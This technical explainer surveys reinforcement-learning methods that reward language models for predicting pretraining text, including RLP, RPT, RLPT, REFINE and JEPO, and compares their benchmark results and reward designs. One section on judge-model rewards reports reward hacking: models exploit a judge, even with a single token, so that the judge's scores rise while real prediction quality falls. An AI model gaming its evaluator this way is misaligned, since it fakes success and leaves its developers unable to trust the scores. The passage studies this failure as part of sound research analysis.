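Writing a thought before every token of a document would take far too much computation, so *RLP* picks one token at random from each document. In its main recipe, it samples 16 thoughts before that token, each up to 2,048 tokens long. Thought length mattered more than any other setting the researchers varied. The model's average score was 34.03% before this training, 11.50% after training with thoughts limited to 64 tokens, and 42.17% with a limit of 2,048.

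They tested the method on two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and NVIDIA's own Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. All versions then went through the same post-training, first fine-tuning on worked reasoning and then RLVR. The scores are percentages averaged over mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.32 | 39.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, more next-token training | 30.85 | 39.90 |
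| Qwen3-1.7B, RLP | 36.03 | 42.51 |
| Nemotron 12B | 42.81 | 65.31 |
| Nemotron 12B, RLP | 61.32 | 68.09 |

The Nemotron result is striking because RLP used only 250 million tokens of text, on a checkpoint trained on 19.8 trillion, and beat a model trained on 20 trillion. *RLP* describes such gains as compounding with post-training, but in percentage points they shrink. The lead falls from 18.5 points to 2.8 for Nemotron, and from 5.2 to 2.6 for Qwen over the version with more next-token training. Part of the early lead may come from learning to reason before answering, which post-training teaches every model anyway. On MMLU-Pro, RLP raised Nemotron from 24% to 53%, and post-training without RLP raised it to 62%. RLP also lowered Nemotron's score on the AMC23 competition problems from 71% to 57%, although after post-training the RLP version was well ahead there too.

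Rollouts take a lot of compute, so comparing RLP with ordinary training on the same text favours RLP. The researchers therefore gave ordinary training more text until the compute matched. On a dataset of mixed reasoning problems, Qwen3-1.7B reached 43.36% with RLP and 170 million tokens. Ordinary training reached 35.01% with the same number of tokens and 38.04% with 6 billion, about 35 times as many. The compute estimate favours ordinary training, because it counts generating a token as equal to training on one, when generating takes about a third of the arithmetic. These scores are from before post-training, when RLP's lead is largest. The comparison after post-training used the ordinary model trained on equal text, not the one trained with equal compute.

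### Graded or all-or-nothing?

*RLP* also compares the two single-token methods directly, on Qwen3-1.7B. With equal amounts of OmniMATH text, RLP scored 43.35% on average and RPT 41.69%. RPT had an advantage in this test, because it rewarded many tokens in each document and RLP only one. In a second test, on the mixed reasoning data, the researchers equalised the compute and the number of rewarded tokens. RLP then scored 42.86% and RPT 35.68%. (An appendix gives the relative improvement as 16%, while these scores imply 20%, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.)

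The pattern fits the idea that a graded reward carries more information per position. If each of eight rollouts has a 2% chance of predicting the right token, all eight fail 85% of the time, and RPT then gets no gradient. RLP can still rank eight thoughts when all of them leave the right token unlikely. A small base model will meet many such positions, and RPT started from a strong reasoning model.

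The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grading, though, because RLP also chooses its tokens at random instead of by entropy and applies its updates only to the thought. When Dong and colleagues gave partial credit within RPT, it did about as well as the prefix reward, but their partial credit didn't measure information gain. The two tests in *RLP* also used different datasets, so we can't attribute all of the gap's growth from 1.7 points to 7.2 to the number of rewarded tokens.

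### Putting ordinary training back

In *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the all-or-nothing reward but change most of the training around it. They sort tokens into easy, medium and hard by entropy, and shift gradually towards the harder ones between 30% and 70% of the way through training. They reduce the requested length of thoughts from 800 tokens to 160 over training, and give a small reward for hitting it. They also apply the ordinary next-token loss, with a weight of 0.1, to all tokens not selected for reinforcement learning. From the same starting model as RPT, their method reached an average next-token accuracy of 46.87%, against 35.85% for RPT, with thoughts about a fifth as long.

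The next-token loss contributed most of this. Without it, accuracy fell to 33.84%, below RPT. Removing the length budget lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and removing the curriculum lowered it by 3.7.

The same experiments cast doubt on RPT's value as preparation for RLVR. After further reinforcement learning on 4,096 mathematics problems, the original model reached 51.00%, the RPT model 48.50%, and the model from Tian and colleagues 54.67%. Dong and colleagues had found that the RPT model did much better than the original, but they used only 256 training problems. Perhaps RPT gives an early advantage that disappears with more training data.

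Ordinary next-token training may have looked weak in the original RPT experiment because of how Dong and colleagues applied it. Their baseline trained a reasoning model on only short written solutions, which probably taught it to stop reasoning. To avoid this, Tang, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter base model on 421,000 short human solutions together with 152,000 long reasoning traces from a stronger model. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on the long traces alone and then applied RPT to the short solutions. Both models went through the same RLVR.

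On six sets of competition problems, the mixed fine-tuning scored 67.4% and RPT scored 64.2%, though RPT used more than 60 times as much compute. A model that never saw the short solutions scored about 59%, so RPT did gain from them, but less than ordinary training did. Fine-tuning on the short solutions first and the long traces afterwards gave only about 52%, so the order of the data also mattered. *RLP*'s baseline used roughly that order, with continued training on documents before fine-tuning on reasoning, so a mixed baseline might have narrowed RLP's lead.

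The ranking was reversed before RLVR. The mixed model was about 20 points behind all the others on average because it had learned two conflicting formats and sometimes skipped its reasoning, which RLVR soon fixed.

Tang, Fang and colleagues also inserted an RPT stage between the mixed fine-tuning and RLVR, to check whether RPT had seen too little of the text. Final scores fell slightly, from 87.5% to 86.4% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 55.0% to 53.7% on the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament. All the training data was mathematical, and they tried only one ratio of short solutions to long traces. Their single-token runs used RPT's reward, so RLP's graded reward has yet to be compared with mixed fine-tuning.

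## How is a model rewarded for predicting a whole segment?

Rewards for predicting several tokens are older than RPT and RLP. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, March 2024) trained a model to write short thoughts in the middle of ordinary web text, and rewarded each thought for how well it predicted the next few tokens. In RLPT (2025), the model still writes a thought, but then writes the whole next sentence. In REFINE (2026), the model writes only five tokens and no thought, so the method is useful for checking the effect of a longer target alone.

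### Quiet-STaR: one thought, several tokens

An earlier method, STaR, had a model write out its reasoning for test questions and trained it on the reasoning that led to right answers. Quiet-STaR extends this to any text by using the document's next tokens in place of the answer.

After every token of a passage, the model writes several thoughts of a fixed length, for example 12 tokens. It can write the thoughts for all positions at once because each thought depends only on the text before it. The model then predicts the next token both with and without the thought, and a small network sets how much weight each prediction gets. The weighting is included because the model hasn't been trained on documents with thoughts in the middle, so at first the thoughts make its predictions worse.

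A thought's reward is the log-probability that the combined prediction gives to the next few real tokens, minus the average for all thoughts at the same position. A policy gradient makes the better thoughts more likely. Zelikman and colleagues ignored negative rewards because training was more stable without them, and they also trained the model on the ordinary next-token loss.

They used several tokens because they wanted the reward to depend less on the exact next word and more on the meaning of what follows. This can change which thought gets the higher reward. In the recipe example, one thought gave the words "two large eggs" probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.95, and another gave them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9. The second would score higher if only "two" counted, but multiplying all three probabilities gives the first 0.114 and the second 0.036, so training reinforces the first.

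Quiet-STaR uses teacher forcing within the target, so the model still has the real "two" as context when it predicts "large". Its score is a likelihood reward, which measures how probable the real text becomes after the thought. The model never generates its own version of the text, and it gets no reward for making a paraphrase more probable.

Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on web pages with a lot of mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, without any training on either test. Longer thoughts gave larger gains. Training on general web text helped less, raising accuracy to 8.1% and 42.6%.

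The longer target contributed little to these results. Scoring more than one token instead of just one added 0.3 points on GSM8K and 3.1 on CommonsenseQA, and with 12-token thoughts, scoring more than two gave no further gain. The thoughts looked more coherent when the target was longer, but nobody measured this. Twelve tokens may be too few to plan a sentence. Some of the helpful thoughts were little more than rough drafts of the next words. For example, after "The first of these tends to", one thought began "in some sense" and went on to "the more difficult", while the document had "trickiest for students".

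Thinking after every token is also wasteful. Two 12-token thoughts at each position of a 256-token passage add up to about 6,000 tokens, yet the model's predictions hardly improved on average, because most of the benefit was on a minority of difficult tokens. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) avoids the extra computation at inference by training such a model further, in stages, until it predicts without thoughts. RLPT instead reduces the number of thoughts by generating each one for a whole sentence.

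### RLPT: writing the next sentence

RLPT is short for Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data. Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, released a first version in September 2025 and published a revised one in July 2026. The revised method has six steps:

1. **Split the text.** Li and colleagues sampled a billion tokens of web text, including encyclopedia articles, scientific writing and forum discussions, after removing duplicates, personal information and any overlap with the tests. A standard language-processing program divided it into 23 million sentences. They dropped sentences shorter than 16 tokens or longer than 256, and sentences with more than 2,048 tokens of text before them. This left 9 million targets, each with its preceding text as context.
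2. **Prepare the model.** A model that has only learned to continue text may not follow an instruction to reason first and answer afterwards. A cold start, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples of instructions and responses, teaches it to do so.
3. **Ask for a sentence.** The prompt shows the context and asks for the most probable next sentence. The model has to reason step by step and then put only its prediction between two tags, so that a program can extract it.
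4. **Sample eight rollouts.** Each contains a thought and a predicted sentence.
5. **Judge them.** A second language model compares each prediction with the real continuation and returns 1 if the prediction conveys the same meaning as its opening, and 0 otherwise. The judge does not see the thought.
6. **Update the model.** GRPO turns the eight verdicts into advantages, which apply to both the thoughts and the predictions.

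Each training step used 1,024 contexts. The 512 steps therefore covered about 524,000 contexts, or 6% of the available targets, and produced 4.2 million rollouts.

### The palpigrade puzzle as a training example

In a successful rollout on the leg-counting puzzle, the trained 8-billion-parameter model begins its thought by summarising the passage. It then predicts that the solution will next check the five children's answers, and only after that calculates the remainders (4, 3, 3, 1 and 5) that point to Edith.

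An ordinary mathematics question would train the model only on the division. Here the model also has to predict what the writer is likely to say next, and the judge gives a single verdict on both. A rollout could do all five divisions correctly and still fail because it predicted a different sentence.

Other targets in the same passage are much less useful. "Who is right?" would be too short to pass the filter. The sentence listing what each child says is long enough, but the model could not predict those numbers by reasoning. Unlike RPT, RLPT has no filter for uncertainty. GRPO makes unpredictable sentences mostly harmless because eight failures produce no update, but the model still has to generate all eight rollouts. With the smallest model, all eight predictions failed for most contexts. Li and colleagues list this inefficiency among the method's limitations and suggest selecting text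 that contains more reasoning.

### Other ways to choose the segment

The first version of RLPT alternated between two tasks. In the second, the model saw the text on both sides of a gap and had to fill in the missing sentence or solution step. Li and colleagues expected this to teach the model to use context from both directions, and thought it would suit tasks such as completing code. They reported results only for the two tasks together, so the contribution of the gap-filling task is unknown. The published version does not include the gap-filling task.

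Li and colleagues also tried using a language model to divide text into single reasoning steps. In preliminary tests, steps gave no clear improvement over sentences, even though one sentence in mathematical writing may hold a single formula and the next the solution to an entire subproblem. They gave no figures for this comparison, so it's only weak evidence that the exact boundaries don't matter.

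### How much did RLPT improve the models?

Li and colleagues tested the published version on three models. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on eight tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics. Every model in the lower half has also had RLVR training on a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Original | Cold start | Cold start + next-token training | Cold start + RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
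| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.21 | 40.03 | 38.45 | 42.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.87 | 58.70 | 56.89 | 61.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.16 | 33.41 | 31.32 | 35.92 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after RLVR | 42.02 | 41.92 | 43.34 | 44.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, after RLVR | 57.67 | 61.90 | 60.79 | 64.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after RLVR | 35.78 | 35.89 | 36.42 | 38.16 |

RLPT's measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. The smallest Qwen model gained 13.4 points in total, but 10.8 of those came from the cold start, before it had begun predicting sentences. The paper mainly compares RLPT with next-token training on the same documents, and RLPT leads by 4.1 to 4.6 points before RLVR. But next-token training made all three models worse than they were after the cold start. Li and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills as it trains on new material. Raw documents contain few examples of answering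 a question, so the models probably lost some of what the cold start had taught them.

About two-fifths of RLPT's lead over next-token training therefore comes from the baseline getting worse. RLPT's margin over the cold start is a fairer measure because it shows what RLPT added to the model it began with. RLPT gained 2.56 points on the smaller Qwen model, 2.77 on the larger one and 2.51 on Llama. Most of that gain remains after RLVR, at 2.36, 2.24 and 2.27 points.

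For the two smaller models, though, next-token training overtakes the cold start after RLVR, and RLPT's lead over next-token training on Qwen3-1.7B shrinks from 4.14 points to 0.94. The next-token models may have learned something from the documents that showed only after RLVR restored their ability to answer questions. The cold-start model never saw the documents, so comparing RLPT with it doesn't test whether RLPT is a better way to learn from them.

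On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 19.2% to 26.0%, which accounts for a third of its average gain over the cold start. Guessing would score 25% because each question has four options, so the model may mainly have become better at giving a valid answer. The 8-billion-parameter model scored well above chance and improved on all eight tests, which is stronger evidence of a real gain.

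Li and colleagues used the cold start as the main baseline in their first version. Its results for Qwen3-4B on the AIME, which has 30 problems a year, are among the largest they reported. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers over 64 attempts at each problem.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 20.6 | 21.9 |
| Cold start + RLPT | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Cold start + RLVR | 27.6 | 27.7 |
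| Cold start + RLPT + RLVR | 29.9 | 29.0 |

RLPT alone did almost as well as RLVR, although its reward came from predicting text rather than checking final answers. But the training text for this version included selected mathematical questions with answers, not just general web text. RLPT's lead over the cold start also fell from 6.6 and 5.3 points to 2.3 and 1.3 after RLVR, which is less than the 3.3 points that one AIME problem is worth. The chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts rose from 49.8% to 53.5% on the 2024 problems after RLVR, so the gain in accuracy did not come from a loss of variety.

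Tang, Fang and colleagues included the sentence reward in the same comparison as RPT. After RLVR, the model trained with the sentence reward averaged 63.6% on the competition problems. Its lead over the model that never saw the short solutions grew from 2.3 points before RLVR to about 4.6 points after.

Like RPT, though, RLPT fell short of mixed fine-tuning, in this case by nearly four points. Final scores were also slightly lower on all four competitions that Tang, Fang and colleagues reported when they added a stage of sentence rewards between the mixed fine-tuning and RLVR. On the 2025 AIME, for example, the score fell from 85.7% to 84.7%. RLPT might compare better on the mixed web text it was designed for than on these mathematical solutions.

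### REFINE: five tokens and no thought

All these experiments pair a longer target with a written thought. *Reinforced Fast Weights with Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes the thought. Its method, REFINE, is for fast-weight models, which store what they have read in a fixed-size memory.

An ordinary transformer keeps information about every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text and its computation grows with the square of the length. A fast-weight model instead keeps a matrix W and changes it slightly with every token. For each token, the model computes a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, the information to store under it. With squared error as the loss, the change is:

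W ← W + η · (v − Wk) · kᵀ

Here Wk is what the memory currently returns for that label, and η sets the size of the correction. If the memory already returns v, W doesn't change. To look something up later, the model computes a query q and reads Wq. Because W has a fixed size, storing new information can distort what was stored before.

Under teacher forcing, only real text enters this memory. When the model generates text, its own tokens enter it too, and a mistake can distort the memory for everything that follows. This is the exposure bias that translation researchers worried about, in a model that may be unusually sensitive to it. Hwang and colleagues therefore wanted to train on longer continuations that the model writes itself. A training step works as follows:

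1. The model reads a text of about 16,000 tokens, and the program calculates the entropy at each position, averaged with its neighbours.
2. The program divides the text into eight equal parts and draws one position from each, with probability proportional to e^entropy. A position with an entropy of 3 is about seven times as likely to be drawn as one with an entropy of 1.
3. The model writes five tokens from each chosen position.
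4. The program scores them against the real next five tokens, by the similarity of the model's internal representations, by the share of exact matches, or by the sum of the two.
5. It turns the eight scores into advantages with GRPO's formula.
6. It adds the resulting policy-gradient loss, with a weight of 0.2 or 0.4, to the ordinary next-token loss on the whole text.

In step 5, REFINE compares one prediction from each of eight different positions, whereas RLPT uses GRPO to compare eight predictions of the same sentence. If one position is in the middle of a stock phrase and another is just before a new character's name, the stock phrase will usually get the higher advantage, however well the model did. This should add more noise than bias, since the scores at the other seven positions do not depend on what the model writes at the eighth.

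The reward covers very little of the text. In the first experiment, 100 training steps used about 210 million tokens, but the model wrote about half a million tokens for scoring.

### REFINE's results in three phases

Hwang and colleagues applied REFINE to two small models, LaCT with 760 million parameters and DeltaNet with 1.3 billion, at three phases of training. Mid-training continues the original training on similar text. In post-training, they updated the model on each question's prompt with REFINE and then fine-tuned it on the answer. In test-time training, they updated the model on each test question's prompt, without using the answer, just before the model answered the question.

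The table compares REFINE with next-token training in the same phase. In the post-training and test-time rows, both versions used REFINE in the earlier phases, so the difference comes only from the phase named. The LongBench score is an average over 12 long-text tasks, such as summarising and answering questions. In the retrieval test, the model has to find one of several similar facts hidden in a long text. For the SQuAD and HotpotQA questions, it has to find the answer among many documents.

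| Phase | Test | LaCT, next-token | LaCT, REFINE | DeltaNet, next-token | DeltaNet, REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | LongBench | 13.5 | 16.9 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
| Mid-training | Retrieval | 46.6 | 47.7 | 16.9 | 18.4 |
| Post-training | SQuAD | 21.8 | 25.5 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| Post-training | HotpotQA | 17.5 | 19.8 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Test-time | SQuAD | 24.5 | 27.0 | 11.2 | 12.3 |
| Test-time | HotpotQA | 21.2 | 23.0 | 11.0 | 13.2 |

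REFINE is ahead in every row, but the scores are low and the gaps are small. The paper mostly reports relative improvements, which sound larger. For example, LaCT's 8.5% gain on the two question-answering tests after mid-training is only about 1.3 points. Each of those tests has 200 questions at each of three text lengths, so a score of 25% has a standard error of nearly two points. REFINE's consistent lead is therefore more convincing than any single gap.

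REFINE's steps are also slow. When Hwang and colleagues gave next-token training enough extra text to use at least as much compute as REFINE, it scored 14.7 on LongBench with LaCT, still well below REFINE's 16.9. With DeltaNet, it scored 16.8, nearly the same as REFINE's 17.0.

### What does the longer target do without a thought?

REFINE doesn't use written reasoning, so that can't explain its gains. They could come from the choice of positions, from sampling the model's own continuations, from how the program scores them, or from the length of the target. Several of Hwang and colleagues' experiments help separate these possible causes.

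The extra attention to uncertain positions explains little of the gain. Doubling the weight of the ordinary loss on tokens at those positions gave LongBench scores of 14.3 for LaCT and 15.9 for DeltaNet, only slightly better than plain next-token training. Supervised multi-token prediction with four output heads also helped LaCT little, at 13.9, and DeltaNet's score of 14.5 was lower than with next-token training. Counting exact matches instead of using the similarity score still kept most of the gain for LaCT, at 16.6, and over half of it for DeltaNet, at 16.5.

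Sampling and rewarding the model's own output therefore seems to matter most, but this output does not have to be long. Hwang and colleagues tried continuations of one, three, five and seven tokens. Five worked best for both models, though the best and worst lengths differed by less than one point. LaCT scored above 16 at every length, compared with 13.5 for next-token training. With one-token continuations, the model never builds on its own output, so most of LaCT's gain must come from something else. Length may account for a larger share of DeltaNet's gain, which was only 1.3 points in total.

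Even these small differences may be due to chance. Choosing the most uncertain position in each part of the text gave 16.4 for LaCT and 16.7 for DeltaNet, and choosing the least uncertain gave 16.6 and 16.8. Choosing uniformly at random, which should include positions of both kinds, gave 16.2 and 15.9. It's hard to see why a mixture would do worse than either extreme, so differences of half a point or more may be noise, and the effect of length is about that size.

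To look for a mechanism, Hwang and colleagues also measured how far the memory matrix after a generated answer differed from the matrix after the real answer. The difference was smaller with REFINE than with next-token training, which fits the idea that the model learned to keep its memory accurate while writing. The evidence that longer continuations help with this is weaker. Shortening them from five tokens to three increased the difference from 8.32 to 8.42 on one summarisation task, where individual measurements varied by about 0.13, but reduced it on another.

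REFINE did not improve scores on short texts. On tests of commonsense reasoning and short-range retrieval, LaCT averaged 45.0 with either kind of mid-training, and DeltaNet averaged 50.2 with REFINE and 50.4 without it. These are small models with an unusual kind of memory, and an ordinary transformer, which can look back at every token, might gain less from this training even on long texts. RLPT was tested mostly on short questions that need reasoning, so the REFINE results give little reason to expect gains there from the longer target alone. Training the same model on the same sentences with and without a thought would test this directly, but Li and colleagues always included the thought.

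## How can a prediction be judged when many phrasings are acceptable?

RLPT asks a second language model whether a prediction means the same as the real text, while REFINE compares the two token by token. The scoring rule matters because a document contains only one of the many sentences its writer could have used. Suppose a news story says that inspectors found cracks in two of a bridge's cables, then continues: "The bridge will stay closed for six weeks. Until then, drivers must use the ferry." The target is the sentence about the closure, and a model makes four predictions:

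- Identical: "The bridge will stay closed for six weeks."
- Paraphrase: "It should reopen in six weeks."
- Longer: "The bridge will stay closed for six weeks, so drivers must use the ferry."
- Different: "The bridge will stay closed for three weeks."

Three weeks is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't match the story. A good rule would reward the other three predictions and reject this one. In the calculations below, each word counts as one token and punctuation is ignored.

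### Matching words

An exact comparison gives a point to the identical prediction and nothing to the others. RPT's byte-level prefix rule does the same here, because the longer prediction stops matching the story at the comma. Exact comparison rejects good answers even in mathematics. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that a string comparison treats "pi" and "3.1415926" as different answers, so developers usually write programs that recognise equivalent expressions. Writing a program that recognises equivalent sentences is much harder.

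Counting shared words gives partial credit, but often to the wrong prediction. One common measure is 2m / (a + b), where m is the number of shared words and a and b are the two texts' word counts. The paraphrase shares only "six" and "weeks" with the target and scores 4/14, or 0.29. The longer prediction scores 16/22, or 0.73. The three-week prediction scores highest, at 0.88, because it has seven of the eight words right. Counting runs of words, as BLEU does, wouldn't help, because the three-week prediction also shares a run of six words with the target.

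### Comparing hidden states

REFINE's main reward tries to recognise similar meanings without a judge. At each position, the network computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it then calculates the probabilities of the next token. Hwang and colleagues take the states for the k predicted tokens, h₁ to h_k, and the states for the k real tokens, h*₁ to h*_k, and average their cosine similarities:

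R = (1/k) · Σⱼ cos(hⱼ, h*ⱼ), where cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The exact-match version replaces the cosine with 1 if the two tokens at position j are the same and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward adds the two averages, so its maximum is 2.

Hwang and colleagues publish the cosine rewards for some of LaCT's five-token predictions.

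| Real text | Prediction | Cosine reward |
|---|---|---|
| loved every minute of it | enjoyed every minute of it | 0.961 |
| loved every minute of it | would not recommend it at | 0.463 |
| screen washer fluid are | screen washer software are | 0.922 |
| screen washer fluid are | screen washer fluids | 0.824 |
| is also convergent according | is convergent. Because | 0.578 |
| is also convergent according | must have a value, | 0.574 |

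The reward works well when a synonym replaces the original word, as with "enjoyed" and "loved". It works badly when a prediction has the same meaning as the original but a different number of tokens. "Screen washer software" is nonsense, but it scores higher than "screen washer fluids", probably because its last token, "are", lines up with the real one. "Is convergent" omits "also", which moves every later token forward one place, and it scores hardly better than an unrelated phrase.

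The bridge predictions have the same problem. If the model writes eight tokens, the paraphrase has no token in the right position, even though it contains "six weeks". The three-week prediction matches at seven of the eight positions. With REFINE's usual five tokens, the identical, longer and different predictions would all get a perfect score because each begins "The bridge will stay closed".

The choice between these rewards made little difference. After mid-training, each model's LongBench scores differed by at most half a point across the three rewards. In test-time training, where the model should memorise its prompt, exact matching did slightly better than cosine similarity (18.0 against 17.5 for LaCT). Five-token predictions leave little room for paraphrase, so these results may not carry over to whole sentences. Hwang and colleagues say that the cosine reward gets worse as predictions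 get longer.

### Asking a judge model

Li and colleagues first told RLPT's judge to accept only predictions with exactly the same content as the next sentence. Under this rule, the judge accepts the paraphrase but rejects the longer prediction, because the ferry isn't in the target sentence. Such rejections were common in training because the model tended to write predictions that covered several of the document's sentences.

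They then relaxed the rule by showing the judge several of the sentences that follow and asking whether the prediction paraphrases the beginning of that text. The longer prediction now earns the point because the ferry comes next in the story. The judge's instructions rule out summaries, but "The bridge will stay closed" should also pass, because it matches the opening of the target and stops just before the number, which is the hard part to predict.

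Li and colleagues compared the two rules on Qwen3-1.7B. The prefix rule gave higher rewards in training, fewer contexts where all eight predictions failed, and better benchmark scores. In the first version of the work, it also led to longer responses. The benchmark gain was modest, since both rules' published curves lie between about 40% and 42.6%. Success also remained rare, with an average reward of about 0.1 or below and no successful prediction in at least 70% of contexts.

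Li and colleagues also tested how strong the judge has to be. Their usual judge, gpt-oss-120b, is a large model that uses 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 128 steps with this judge and with two much smaller ones.

| Judge | Average benchmark score (%) | Gain over the cold start |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.08 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.49 | 1.46 |
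| gpt-oss-120b | 41.69 | 1.66 |

Using a judge about the same size as the model being trained preserved nearly two-thirds of the gain. This fits the idea that comparing two sentences is easier than writing the right one. However, the scores differ so little that the ranking of the judges could be due to chance.

### How much do a judge's mistakes matter?

A little algebra suggests why a poor judge can still be useful. Suppose the judge accepts a share a of the correct predictions and a share b of the incorrect ones, and the model is right with probability p. The expected reward is:

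a · p + b · (1 − p) = b + (a − b) · p

The constant b doesn't affect the gradient, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average update is (a − b) times the one a perfect judge would give. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct predictions (a = 0.8) and 5% of incorrect ones (b = 0.05), and the model is right 5% of the time. In 100 rollouts, correct predictions earn an average of 4 points and incorrect ones earn 4.75. Although more than half the points go to wrong predictions, the average update has the same direction as a perfect judge's and three-quarters of its size, but with more noise.

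A judge model's verdict only works as a reward if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to what the trained model can learn to do. If the judge wrongly accepts one style of prediction more often than others, training will favour that style. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) cites attacks that exploit a judge model with a single token. It also describes an experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, who trained models to predict the next turn of a conversation. When they used a judge's verdict as the reward, the judge's scores went up but the real next turn became less probable under the model, and written reasoning made this worse.

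A false rejection, by contrast, denies the model credit for a good thought, and if the judge rejects all eight predictions, the model learns nothing from that context. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit their judge, but they don't report how often any of their judges wrongly accepted or rejected a prediction. Their test with weaker judges also lasted only a quarter as long as their main runs, which gave the model less time to find a judge's weak points. Tang, Wang and colleagues didn't use judges in training because they considered them too unreliable for long or specialised answers and too easy to over-optimise against.

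### Scoring the real text instead

Likelihood rewards, such as those in RLP and Quiet-STaR, avoid the comparison by measuring how probable the real text becomes after a thought. *GeneralThinker* (2026), for example, replaces the model's own answer in the rollout with the reference answer and uses the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward.

It may seem that this must punish a thought for leading to a different phrasing. To see why it often doesn't, split the log-probability of the real sentence into two parts:

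log p(sentence | thought) = log p(meaning | thought) + log p(wording | meaning, thought)

Suppose one thought gives the six-week closure a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.05. After either thought, the story's exact wording has a probability of 0.01 given that meaning. The sentence then has a probability of 0.005 after the first thought and 0.0005 after the second, and the log-probabilities are −5.30 and −7.60. Both are very low, but GRPO uses only the difference between them, 2.30. That difference would be the same if the wording had a probability of one in a million, because the wording's probability cancels out as long as the thoughts don't affect it.

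When a thought makes a different wording more likely, the reward falls even if the meaning is right. Tang, Wang and colleagues explain that a full solution would add up the probabilities of all acceptable answers, which usually requires too much computation. They conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning works better wherever a good automatic check exists.

The reward for a prediction has to be calculated using the real text. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses no reference text and instead rewards a model when a second model finds its response probable. This is useful for open-ended instructions that have no reference answer. But as Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge, it measures how unsurprising a response is, not whether it's correct, so a prediction of a three-week closure could easily score as well as a prediction of a six-week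 one.

### JEPO's lower bound

A model can write many different thoughts before the same sentence, so the sentence's overall probability is an average over all of them. JEPO, the method of Tang, Wang and colleagues, aims to raise the logarithm of this average. Estimating its gradient without bias from a few samples isn't possible, so JEPO uses a lower bound that follows from Jensen's inequality:

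log [average of p(sentence | thought)] ≥ average of [log p(sentence | thought)]

The right-hand side is the ordinary log-probability reward. The two sides are equal only if every thought gives the sentence the same probability, and they can differ widely. Suppose the model writes a good thought half the time and a bad one otherwise, and the sentence has probability 0.1 after a good thought and 0.001 after a bad one. The left side is then log 0.0505, or −2.99, and the right side is −4.61.

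JEPO closes some of this gap by averaging the probabilities from n sampled thoughts before taking the logarithm. In this example, the bound rises to −3.80 with two thoughts and −3.26 with four. A thought's advantage is the logarithm of the group's average probability minus the logarithm of the average without that thought. In a group with one good thought and three bad ones, the good thought gets an advantage of 3.25 and each bad one gets −0.28. The ordinary log-probability reward would give 4.61 and −1.54, so when one attempt in the group succeeds, JEPO penalises the failed ones much less than the ordinary reward does.

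On mathematics problems with short answers, JEPO did about as well on the test set as reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. On proofs, which no simple program can check, it made the reference proofs more probable than supervised fine-tuning did.

### Probability or log-probability?

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* compares several of these rewards on the same models. The table shows its results for Llama 3.2 3B. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

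| Reward or training method | Accuracy on short mathematics answers (%) | Perplexity on proofs | Thought length on proofs (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1 | 3.62 | 474 |
| 1 for a correct answer | 42.7 | – | – |
| Probability of the whole answer | 44.2 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average probability per token | 44.0 | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability of the whole answer | 43.3 | 3.04 | 9 |
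| Supervised fine-tuning, no thought | 14.4 | 3.04 | 5 |

With short answers, all the rewards work about equally well. With proofs, the model learns nothing from the raw probability. If each token of a 100-token proof has a probability of 0.5, the whole proof has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and a thought that doubles this number receives almost no reward. With log-probability, the same doubling adds 0.69 to the reward, however improbable the proof is. Averaging the tokens' probabilities instead of multiplying them also avoids the problem. These experiments subtracted a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would undo some of the shrinkage in the reward signal.

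The log-probability reward matched supervised fine-tuning on proofs largely because it had become supervised fine-tuning. The model's thoughts shrank from 474 tokens to nine, including the formatting, and the rest of the gain came from training on the proofs themselves. Before training, the real answer tended to be less probable after longer thoughts, which may be why the model dropped them. JEPO did no better in this comparison. Tang, Wang and colleagues beat fine-tuning when they trained for about ten times as long, so useful thoughts about long targets may take much longer to learn.

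### Scoring a forecast with a second model

Ranard's benchmark, released in May 2026, uses likelihood to score a written prediction. It contains 1,363 equation endings from 138 recent papers in physics and mathematics. A model reads 10,000 characters of a paper and the first part of an equation, then writes a forecast of the rest, which is between 50 and 400 characters long. A separate model, the scorer, sees the equation completed with this forecast. The prompt then begins the same equation again, and the program reads off the probabilities that the scorer gives to the real ending. If X is the visible text, Z the forecast and Y the real ending, with T tokens, the forecast's lift is:

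lift = (1/T) · [log p(Y | X, Z) − log p(Y | X)]

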